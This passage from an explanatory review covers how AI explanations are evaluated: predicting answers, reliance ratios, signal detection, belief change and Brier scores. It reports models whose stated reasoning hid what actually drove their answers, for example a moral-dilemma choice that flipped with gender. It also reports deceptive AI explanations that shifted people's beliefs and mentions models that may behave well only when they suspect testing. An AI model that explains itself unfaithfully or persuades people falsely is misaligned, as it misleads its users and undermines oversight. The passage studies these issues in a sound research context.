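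For the models that Mayne and colleagues list individually, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and very small models had the highest rates. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. The car should still continue under the stated principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

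Someone who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that gender mattered. The researchers discovered its effect without planting anything in the question, which is an advantage over hint tests. Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to become less informative because better models are less swayed by them, whereas any good model should change its answer when relevant facts change. Hidden bias was not the usual cause of misleading explanations, though. On income prediction, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex did.

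### Learning about the model or about the task

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. The advantage is small, however. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements, so the replacements provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit.

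A comparison of explanation formats supports the same conclusion. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

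| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step rationale written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence of the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

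Single words were nearly useless, and more fluent wording did not help. Step-by-step rationales did best, but much of their benefit carried over to other models. Llama's rationales improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. One rationale included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help someone predict the answer of any model that read the passage carefully.

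Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of special self-knowledge. They trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior, and used the same kind of data to train each to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The experiment covered unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations, which is more varied than yes-or-no answers about patients, but it tested only two models, each with 8 billion parameters. It also measured predictions rather than written explanations, so it does not directly contradict Mayne and colleagues. Together, the studies suggest that any self-knowledge accounts for a small part of what explanations provide.

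### Tests with people

The gains have been much smaller with human readers. In an earlier study from January, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then read GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

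Each round had 700 predictions, so the rise in accuracy amounts to 14 more correct predictions and may be due to chance. It is an NSG of about 5 percent. The study's stronger model judges gained about 15 points of accuracy, and its weaker ones about 30. The researchers conclude that explanations help people understand model behavior, but the clearest effect was on confidence. Some of that effect may have come from seeing each question twice, since everyone saw the explanation in the second round.

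The volunteers' comments show how explanations helped or misled them. One person learned from an explanation that only eligible students get free or cheaper school lunches, and used this to predict the answer to a question about guaranteed lunches. Another predicted correctly at first, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. This person concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and switched to a wrong prediction.

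Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, ran a harder test using reasoning traces. They asked 80 people with university degrees which earlier sentence in a trace had caused a later one. To determine the right answer, the researchers removed one earlier sentence, had the model write the later sentence again, and counted the removed sentence as a cause if the new version had a different meaning. Each of the 50 questions offered four earlier sentences, only one of which was a cause. Participants chose it 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance, and nobody scored above 48 percent. The most popular choice was right on only 40 percent of the questions.

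Whether this standard is fair depends on what a reader needs to know. In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Most readers would instead look for the source of the number and choose the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters. Deleting that sentence had no such effect, probably because the model could still find the number in the original problem. Deletion tests on highlights have the same problem when evidence is repeated.

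The changes may also have had little effect on the models' final answers. The models solved all the arithmetic problems in the test, and the questions were about the next sentence, not the final answer. A model that writes a different next sentence can still do the same calculation one step later, so readers who missed the cause of a sentence might still have predicted the answer perfectly.

Participants failed the test even though Levy and colleagues told them exactly what counted as a cause, showed them the start of the sentence that the model wrote after the deletion, and paid bonuses for high scores. They were correct 38 percent of the time for DeepSeek R1 and 21 percent for Qwen3-32B. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that people were following a consistent idea of how reasoning works that did not fit Qwen. The test is a fair warning to a supervisor who wants to identify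 the sentence in a trace where a model went wrong. It is poor evidence on whether traces help people predict answers, because no participant tried to predict any.

People's opinions don't settle that question either. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had separate groups of 25 people rate different kinds of trace. DeepSeek R1's original traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5 on measures such as whether readers could anticipate the next steps, while summaries of the same traces scored about 4.5 on most of them. But the participants only rated how predictable a trace felt, and Hase and Bansal found that such impressions were a poor guide to actual predictions.

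### Predicting an answer and knowing whether it is right

The main objection to simulatability is that a person can predict a model's answer without knowing whether to believe it. The man with the sore knee could correctly predict the chatbot's answer about naproxen and still not know whether following it could harm his kidneys.

Chen and colleagues found that models can be easier to predict on a task where they make more mistakes. On factual questions, the models were right 76 percent of the time, and predictions based on their explanations matched their answers 80 percent of the time. When choosing which of two replies people had preferred, the models were right only 67 percent of the time, but the predictions matched their choices 89 percent of the time.

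Supporters can reply that prediction helps people find mistakes when they have knowledge the model lacks. A reader who learns that a model treats all birds as able to fly, and who knows about penguins, can tell where the model will fail. A bank employee who learns that a loan model relies on postcode can overrule it when the postcode is irrelevant. This works only if the reader knows enough to judge the rule. The man with the sore knee didn't, and a person supervising a more capable model may often not know enough either.

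The objection also works in reverse, because a reader who knows the right answers can appear to understand the model. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, and a reader without an explanation predicts its answers 75 percent of the time. The explanation then teaches the reader the subject so well that they can answer every question correctly. If they give those answers as predictions, they will match the model 90 percent of the time, for an NSG of 0.60, without having learned anything about where it goes wrong. This problem grows as models become more accurate. It may also be part of why explanations by other models help almost as much as a model's own.

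Hase and Bansal's design prevents this. Their model is wrong on half the questions, so a reader who always gives the right answer will match it only half the time. Mayne and colleagues balanced the correct answers to their questions but not how often the models were right. Reporting NSG separately for the models' right and wrong answers would show whether explanations help readers predict the models' mistakes.

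Karvonen and colleagues raise a more practical doubt. Anyone who can run a model can try the changed question instead of predicting the result, so a good score has no direct use to them. They defend the test as a stand-in for questions that rerunning the model can't settle, such as whether it behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. Their own results give little reason for confidence on such questions. They gave a predictor model three tools that describe another model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

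## The case for measuring readers' decisions

A nurse deciding whether to give a drug needs to know whether the AI's answer about this patient is right, not what it would say about another patient. Many researchers in human-computer interaction therefore hold that an explanation is useful if its readers accept more of the AI's right answers and reject more of its wrong ones.

To measure readers' decisions, researchers need only the correct answer to each question and a record of what the reader did. They don't have to establish the model's true reasons or rely on what people say about their own trust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) mention customers who distrust their bank adviser but decide that following the advice is still the best option. A questionnaire about trust would wrongly suggest that those customers reject the advice.

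*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) states the strongest form of this view. It values an explanation by how much it could improve a specified decision, as a farmer might value a weather forecast by how much it helps him time the harvest. It distinguishes the best performance anyone could reach with the explanation, the part of the explanation's value that people's decisions do not already capture, and the improvement people make when they get it. If an explanation could add a lot but people improve only a little, they are failing to use information it contains, and a better display might help. Changing the display won't help if the explanation has nothing to add.

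If explanations are judged by readers' decisions, Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined display of random highlights would count as a good explanation, because people would decide better with it. Supporters of this view can accept that when only the decision matters, as with a diagnosis. But this defence doesn't address the complaint of the woman whose bank gave her a false reason for refusing a loan.

### Accuracy and its two baselines

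Decision accuracy is the share of people's final decisions that are right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 16 of them reported it. The number means little without Haufe and colleagues' two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. If a doctor with an AI beats the doctor but not the AI, the hospital would get more right answers by leaving the doctor out. Schemmer and colleagues therefore call reliance appropriate only when the pair beats both:

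accuracy of person with AI > the higher of (accuracy of person alone, accuracy of AI alone)

Suppose a radiologist and an AI read the same 100 scans. Both are right on 60 and wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is right on 20 and the radiologist on 10. Alone, the AI scores 80 percent and the radiologist 70. If she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her, she has to decide at least 21 of the 30 disagreements correctly to beat the AI.

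### Two reliance ratios

Schemmer and colleagues measure how people settle such disagreements. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's answer and may change their own. Two ratios summarize the result:

relative AI reliance = times a wrong reader switched to a right AI ÷ times the reader was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = times a right reader resisted a wrong AI ÷ times the reader was right and the AI wrong

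The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If both said "tumor" and the final answer was "tumor", nobody can tell whether the AI had any influence. A plain count of accepted answers would include such cases, so a reader who ignored the AI could appear well guided by it.

Suppose the radiologist switches to the AI's answer in 9 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own in 7 of the 10 cases where only she is right. Her relative AI reliance is 0.45 and her relative self-reliance is 0.70. She finishes with 60 + 9 + 7 = 76 right answers, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI. She corrected 7 of the AI's mistakes but rejected 11 of its right answers. If she had switched in 14 of the 20 cases, she would have rejected only 6 and finished with 81 right answers, more than either she or the AI gets alone.

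In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. About half saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw highlights from LIME. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent without highlights and 38.9 percent with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent without highlights and 69.5 percent with them, a difference that may be due to chance. Even with highlights, people were right only 56.3 percent of the time, not significantly more often than people working alone.

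People in the group without highlights mostly kept their first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to the AI's answer in 29.6 percent of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 28.1 percent of the cases where it would have misled them. The researchers took the group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise.

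The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to more switching to right answers than highlights did, but to less resistance to wrong answers than no explanation. If only one ratio had been reported, the explanations with examples would have looked helpful or harmful depending on which ratio it was.

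### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory quantifies discrimination and the acceptance threshold using only the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that people accept. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study people who watch for AI errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to people who receive AI advice.

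The theory assumes that every answer strikes the reader as more or less believable. Right answers seem more believable on average, but some wrong ones seem very believable too, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the centers of the curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives its unit as the standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's spread. The reader accepts every answer above some level of believability, and *c*, the acceptance threshold, gives the position of that level relative to the midpoint between the curves:

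*d′* = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of right answers accepted) + *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function *z* converts a percentage to a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Suppose Ana accepts 84 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, while Ben accepts 50 percent of right answers and 16 percent of wrong ones. Both have a *d′* of 1, but Ana's *c* is −0.5, meaning she leans toward accepting, and Ben's is +0.5, meaning he leans toward rejecting. If half the answers are right, each makes the correct decision 67 percent of the time. An explanation that changed Ben's acceptance rates to match Ana's would change many of his decisions without making him better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

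Berger and colleagues calculate *d′* and *c* only from cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. The results of Schemmer and colleagues allow the same calculation, because the share of wrong advice accepted is 1 minus relative self-reliance. By this reference's calculation, *d′* was 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them, while *c* fell from 0.56 to 0.40. The highlights may have helped people slightly to tell good advice from bad, and they also made people more willing to take advice in general.

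A lower threshold for accepting the AI's answers is sometimes appropriate. Berger and colleagues show that a neutral threshold works best when the person and the AI are equally accurate, and that people should accept more of the AI's answers when it is more accurate than they are. In one of their datasets, also on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. Those people would have gained by accepting more of its answers even if they had learned nothing about which ones were wrong. But they wouldn't need explanations for that, since a line on the screen giving the AI's accuracy could have the same effect.

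Accuracy alone cannot separate the two kinds of change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, with no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that people's threshold changed even though their accuracy did not differ significantly. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some had no help, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. In this study, *c* measures how readily people said that a theme was present, whatever the AI had said. Recommendations alone lowered *c* by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34.

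Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias and compare it to a forensic analyst who needs less evidence to name a suspect. The comparison is a fair warning about which errors people make. However, the study's baseline threshold was very cautious, at 1.16, so the recommendations moved people toward neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on whether reporting a nonexistent theme is worse than missing a real one.

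### Exam questions with half the answers wrong

The experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati shows how much these distinctions matter. It used problems from India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. Participants first said whether they could solve a problem, and those who said they immediately knew the answer chose one and rated their confidence in it. Everyone then saw the AI's answer with the explanation assigned to their group, and judged whether the answer was correct.

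In one problem, the AI correctly gave the value of an integral as π²/4 − 2. The one-sided justification gave the calculation in a few lines. The two-sided explanation began with a similar argument and then listed ways the answer might be wrong, such as a misapplied symmetry rule or a forgotten factor of one half, but the answer contained no actual error. The trace reached the same result at much greater length and included several checks of whether a rule applied.

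The table gives the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report for each group. The last three columns are this reference's calculations from those rates.

| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Decision accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
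| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper's own accuracy figures differ from these by up to 1.3 points, apparently because its tables count slightly different sets of responses.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this. People who read the trace had the highest *d′* of any group, because the trace raised acceptance only of right answers. The one-sided justification raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones, so people who read it also had a higher *d′* than the control group.

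The two-sided explanation and the summary both led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, although the paper says only the two-sided explanation did. The summary's changes were 5.6 and 3.2 points. The two-sided explanation stands out for its effect on wrong answers, which people accepted 7.3 points less often than the control group did. It also barely changed their threshold, while the trace lowered it. A hospital that fears a wrong answer far more than a missed right one could reasonably prefer the two-sided explanation to the trace, even though the two led to almost the same accuracy.

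Any of these differences could be due to chance, though. Each group made so few judgments that its *d′* has a margin of error of roughly 0.36. The gap between the trace and no explanation is 0.42, with a margin of about 0.50, so the true effect could be zero. Even when combined, the four explanation groups do not differ clearly from the control group. The difference of 0.03 between the trace and the two-sided explanation is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

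The choice of problems adds to the uncertainty. Every participant judged the same four problems, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, plus four drawn at random from a larger set. Half of all judgments about wrong answers therefore concern the same two problems. If the trace for one of those contained an obvious blunder, the results for traces in general would look better than they should.

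The effects also seemed to depend on what participants already knew. Those who said they could not solve a problem were right 46.7 percent of the time without an explanation, 56.7 percent with the two-sided explanation and 58.9 percent with the trace. Those who knew the answer at once did best with no explanation, at 80.0 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for the trace and 61.5 percent for the two-sided explanation. The figures for this second group probably rest on few judgments, but it is still plausible that an argument against an answer helps people who have no opinion and unsettles those who already have a good one.

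### Which explanations people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided justifications, 72.4 percent of the two-sided explanations, 64.0 percent of the summaries and 56.5 percent of the traces. Participants found the one-sided justifications most helpful, although these came from a model that had seen only the problem and the answer. Only the traces had been produced by the answering model on its way to the answer.

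People accepted 86.7 percent of answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they called it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they called it unhelpful (66.7 percent, compared with 55.8 percent). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, according to Palod and colleagues. A confusing trace may therefore have served as a warning, which would help explain the high *d′* of the group that read traces. With two-sided explanations, people were instead correct more often when they found the text helpful (64.0 percent) than when they did not (50.9 percent).

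These ratings are a strong argument for measuring decisions. A company that chose an explanation format by asking its users would have picked the one-sided justification, whose readers accepted more wrong answers than any other group.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Requiring people to accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones means judging them with hindsight. If a doctor follows an AI that is right in 99 of 100 such cases, and this is the one it gets wrong, the decision counts as overreliance even though the doctor had no better option. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this usual definition lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they appear to rely on it too little. Yet studies that count individual mistakes often find that most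 of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly. Their benchmark is the score this decision-maker would get, and their baseline is the higher of the scores that the person and the AI get alone. For the radiologist, the baseline is 80. If the scans contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 90, and her score of 76 is 14 points below it.

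She followed the AI in 12 of the 30 disagreements, and it was right in 9 of those. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 12 times would pick 12 cases where it was right and score 60 + 12 + 10 = 82. So 8 of the 14 missing points come from following the AI too rarely, and 6 come from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 10 here, to get a reliance loss of 0.8 and a discrimination loss of 0.6.

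The two losses call for different remedies. The radiologist might follow the AI more often if someone told her how accurate it is, but choosing the right cases in which to follow it takes more careful reading or a better display of the evidence. In this framework, an explanation can't help an ideal decision-maker, who could already infer everything in it from the scan and the AI's answer. It can only help people who would not have extracted that information themselves. The main practical difficulty is that researchers have to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could learn from each case, which they can do only roughly in most real tasks.

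### Objections to the experiments

Studies of decisions cost much more than text scores. Palod and colleagues paid each of 125 participants $3 plus a bonus of up to $2, which comes to at most $625 for about 1,000 judgments. That is more than a hundred times what Young paid to have a language model grade a single trace. A company about to show explanations to millions of people could easily afford this, but the participants were laypeople, and experiments with doctors or engineers cost far more. Reliable results also need larger groups than Palod and colleagues had. They would have needed roughly 75 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference in *d′* like the one between the trace and no explanation. The average study in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 participants, enough for only 62 in each of five groups.

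Participants also tend to differ from the people who will use the system. In that review, 20 of the 22 studies relied on laypeople or crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Supporters can point to the datasets of Berger and colleagues, which include dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists judging growths in the colon. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the shift they found, because knowledge of the task was associated with better discrimination but had no effect on the threshold. That conclusion goes too far, since all their participants were laypeople and some were just better at word puzzles. For research on supervising advanced AI, however, participants who cannot solve the problem may be the right ones, because a human supervisor will often be in the same position.

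The error rates in these experiments are artificial. The AI in the study by Schemmer and colleagues was 86 percent accurate, but they selected reviews so that participants saw it fail half the time, the same rate as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. A high error rate is practical because a person who judged eight answers from an AI that was right 95 percent of the time would usually see no mistakes. Researchers can correct for this afterward by weighting the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers according to how often an AI is right in real use. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, the readers of traces would have made the correct decision 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for someone who accepted every answer.

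People would probably behave differently in that setting. Readers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, so the share of wrong answers they accept could rise. They might also accept far more right answers, which would make the 73.6 percent too pessimistic. An experiment with a 50 percent error rate can show whether an explanation helps people spot mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how many they would catch in daily work.

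Asking people for a first answer, as the reliance ratios require, also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that participants who have already committed to an answer may cling to it, which could explain the low relative AI reliance in their results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which asked for a first answer. One alternative is to have a separate group answer without the AI and use its answers to estimate what the others would have said alone. Berger and colleagues do this for several datasets. This method avoids the commitment, but it gives only averages for each question and doesn't show how any one person's answer changed.

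Long experiments may also make people careless. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier studies in which participants did 20 to 50 tasks in a row. In the paper's own experiment, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation with an AI's help. The AI gave one wrong answer in every block of five biographies, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. It rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last, while people spent less and less time on each biography.

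If fatigue were the cause, shorter sessions should have helped, so some participants received the blocks one at a time, at least an hour apart. This had no clear benefit, and in one analysis this group relied on wrong answers more. Within this group, overreliance fell slightly over time among people who saw no explanations, but there were so few of them that this may be noise. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiresome as the long one. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people were tired or had come to trust the AI.

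The control group gets tired too. If everyone judges the same number of tasks, fatigue raises overreliance in every group, and the difference between groups still measures the explanation's effect. This fails only if some explanations tire readers more than others, as a trace of several hundred words may well do. Fatigue is less of a concern with the eight problems Palod and colleagues used than with a series of 50, although hard exam problems tire people faster than biographies do.

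Raees and Papangelis point out that almost all existing measures assume that an answer is right or wrong and that the reader accepts or rejects it, a problem that better experiments will not solve. Someone who asks a chatbot for a treatment plan may get five suggestions, follow three and adapt one, and there is no answer key for judging that decision. Even where a key exists, recording only whether the reader accepts the answer leaves out how sure they are. A reader who moves from 51 to 99 percent confidence in a wrong answer accepts it both times, so accuracy, the reliance ratios and *d′* would not change.

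## The case for measuring how readers' beliefs change

How sure people are affects what they do next, even when their answer stays the same. If the man with the sore knee is 55 percent sure that the chatbot is right about ibuprofen, he may take one tablet and ask a pharmacist before taking it every day. If the explanation makes him 95 percent sure, he has little reason to ask anyone and will probably miss his best chance of catching the mistake.

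Researchers can also use a stated belief to predict more than one decision. Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor considering a biopsy. The doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and a fixed amount for skipping it. If skipping is worth 0.5, the doctor should do the biopsy whenever the disease is more than 50 percent likely. If skipping is worth 0.7, the disease has to be more than 70 percent likely. If the doctor puts the chance at 60 percent, researchers can expect a biopsy in the first case but not in the second, while a recorded decision would cover only one case. For this reason, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, recommend asking people for their beliefs instead of or in addition to their decisions.

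### Belief switch and belief shift

The usual method is to ask people what they believe before and after they read the AI's response. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, did this with 304 people, who each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from an online forum. Participants set a slider between 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) and 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement). They could not choose 50, so they had to lean one way. After reading the AI's response, they set the slider again, with their first position still marked on it.

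Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from each answer, so that beliefs run from −50 to 50 and the sign shows which side the person is on. If *x₁* is the belief before reading, *x₂* is the belief after, and *a* is 1 when the AI supports the claim and −1 when it opposes it, then:

belief switch = 1 if *x₁* and *x₂* have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = *a* × (*x₂* − *x₁*)

A person who changes sides may move less than one who becomes surer of the same answer. Suppose a woman is 60 percent sure that a claim is true, and an AI that supports the claim brings her to 85 percent. Measured from 50 percent, her belief goes from 10 to 35, which is a shift of 25 with no switch. If the AI had opposed the claim and brought her down to 45 percent, her belief would have gone from 10 to −5, which is a switch but a shift of only 15.

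The AI's responses varied in detail and tone. The more detailed ones contained at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the others had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. The tone was hedged ("might"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). The table shows the estimated effects.

| Difference between responses | Odds of a belief switch | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
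| More detail instead of less | 2.4 times as high | +3.7 points |
| Neutral tone instead of hedged | 2.1 times as high | +5.8 points |
| Emphatic tone instead of hedged | No clear effect | +3.4 points |

Emphatic wording moved people toward the AI's position without clearly making more of them change sides, so a count of changed answers would have missed its effect. Such a count would also have missed almost two-thirds of all movements toward the AI. People switched to the AI's side in 21.0 percent of all cases. In another 28.7 percent they already agreed with the AI and became surer, and in 9.0 percent they disagreed with it and became less sure without changing sides.

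### Why a larger change is not a better one

Belief shift measures how far people move toward the AI's position, whether or not that position is true. On the factual claims, the AI was always right, although participants did not know this, and the share of people on the correct side rose from 63.3 to 80.0 percent. On the opinions, the AI agreed with the participant's first view half the time and opposed it the other half. Agreement with the AI rose almost as much, from 50.0 to 65.2 percent.

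An experiment with deliberately false explanations shows how misleading the size of a belief change can be. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, collected 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 people. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label marking the headline as true or false. Others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. Some of the verdicts were deceptive, with a true headline labelled false or a false one labelled true.

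Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Ranking the explanations by how much they changed beliefs would have put the deceptive ones first. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may persuade for the same reasons that false news spreads, such as novelty and emotion.

A simpler reason may be that people can only change their estimates as far as the scale allows. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, then saw an AI's one-line verdict and could revise their estimate. When the AI agreed with someone who was already almost certain, the estimate moved by about 1 percentage point. When the AI's verdict was "over 21" and people had been almost certain of the opposite, their average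 estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8 percent. If most of Danry and colleagues' participants were already right about a headline, an honest explanation could hardly move their beliefs, while a deceptive one had most of the scale in which to move them.

Comparing deceptive explanations with deceptive labels avoids this problem, because both shift belief in the same direction. A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by another 0.72. The explanations therefore did additional harm, but the label alone accounted for about 70 percent of the total effect.

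Some of the deceptive explanations were illogical, meaning they would not have supported the verdict even if true. For false headlines, these were 0.35 points less persuasive, about as much as an explanation added on average. People who rated their knowledge of a topic higher believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's verdict, so the explanation may have made them feel well informed. All these results come from only 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

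### Scoring a belief against the truth

To tell a good change from a bad one, researchers need a score that depends on the truth. The Brier score is a common choice. It is a penalty, so lower is better:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the AI's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who gives the answer a 0.9 probability of being right gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

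The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people do best on average by stating what they really believe. Suppose a woman thinks an answer is 70 percent likely to be right. If she says 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 1, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. A rule that penalized the distance between her stated probability and the outcome, instead of its square, would reward the exaggeration.

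If an explanation raises readers' belief in the AI's answer from 0.6 to 0.8, whether or not the answer is right, the penalty falls from 0.16 to 0.04 on right answers and rises from 0.36 to 0.64 on wrong ones. The average penalty depends on how often the AI is right.

| AI answers that are right | Average penalty before | Average penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
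| 50% | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The explanation is equally persuasive in all three rows and doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet it looks helpful when the AI is right 80 percent of the time, useless at 70 percent and harmful at 50 percent. Readers' beliefs do improve in the top row, because they had been too doubtful, giving 60 percent to answers that were right 80 percent of the time. But, as with the acceptance threshold, telling them the AI's accuracy would have been enough to correct this.

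A better explanation might raise readers' belief in an answer to 0.9 when the answer is right and lower it to 0.4 when the answer is wrong. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the average belief would again be 0.8, but the average penalty would be only 0.04. Researchers can tell the two kinds of explanation apart by reporting the penalty separately for right and wrong answers, and by adding a control group that sees the AI's accuracy but no explanation. Both steps matter more if a developer uses the score as a training reward, since an accurate model could improve its score just by being more persuasive.

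### Rationales for and against an answer

Explanations can also worsen people's beliefs about both correct and incorrect answers. Palta and colleagues collected human judgments on 100 commonsense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, people rated one correct and one incorrect answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw GPT-4o's rationale for the answer, its rationale against the answer, or both. Ratings without a rationale came from an earlier study. The table gives the average ratings.

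| Rationale shown | Social: correct | Social: incorrect | Gap | General: correct | General: incorrect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

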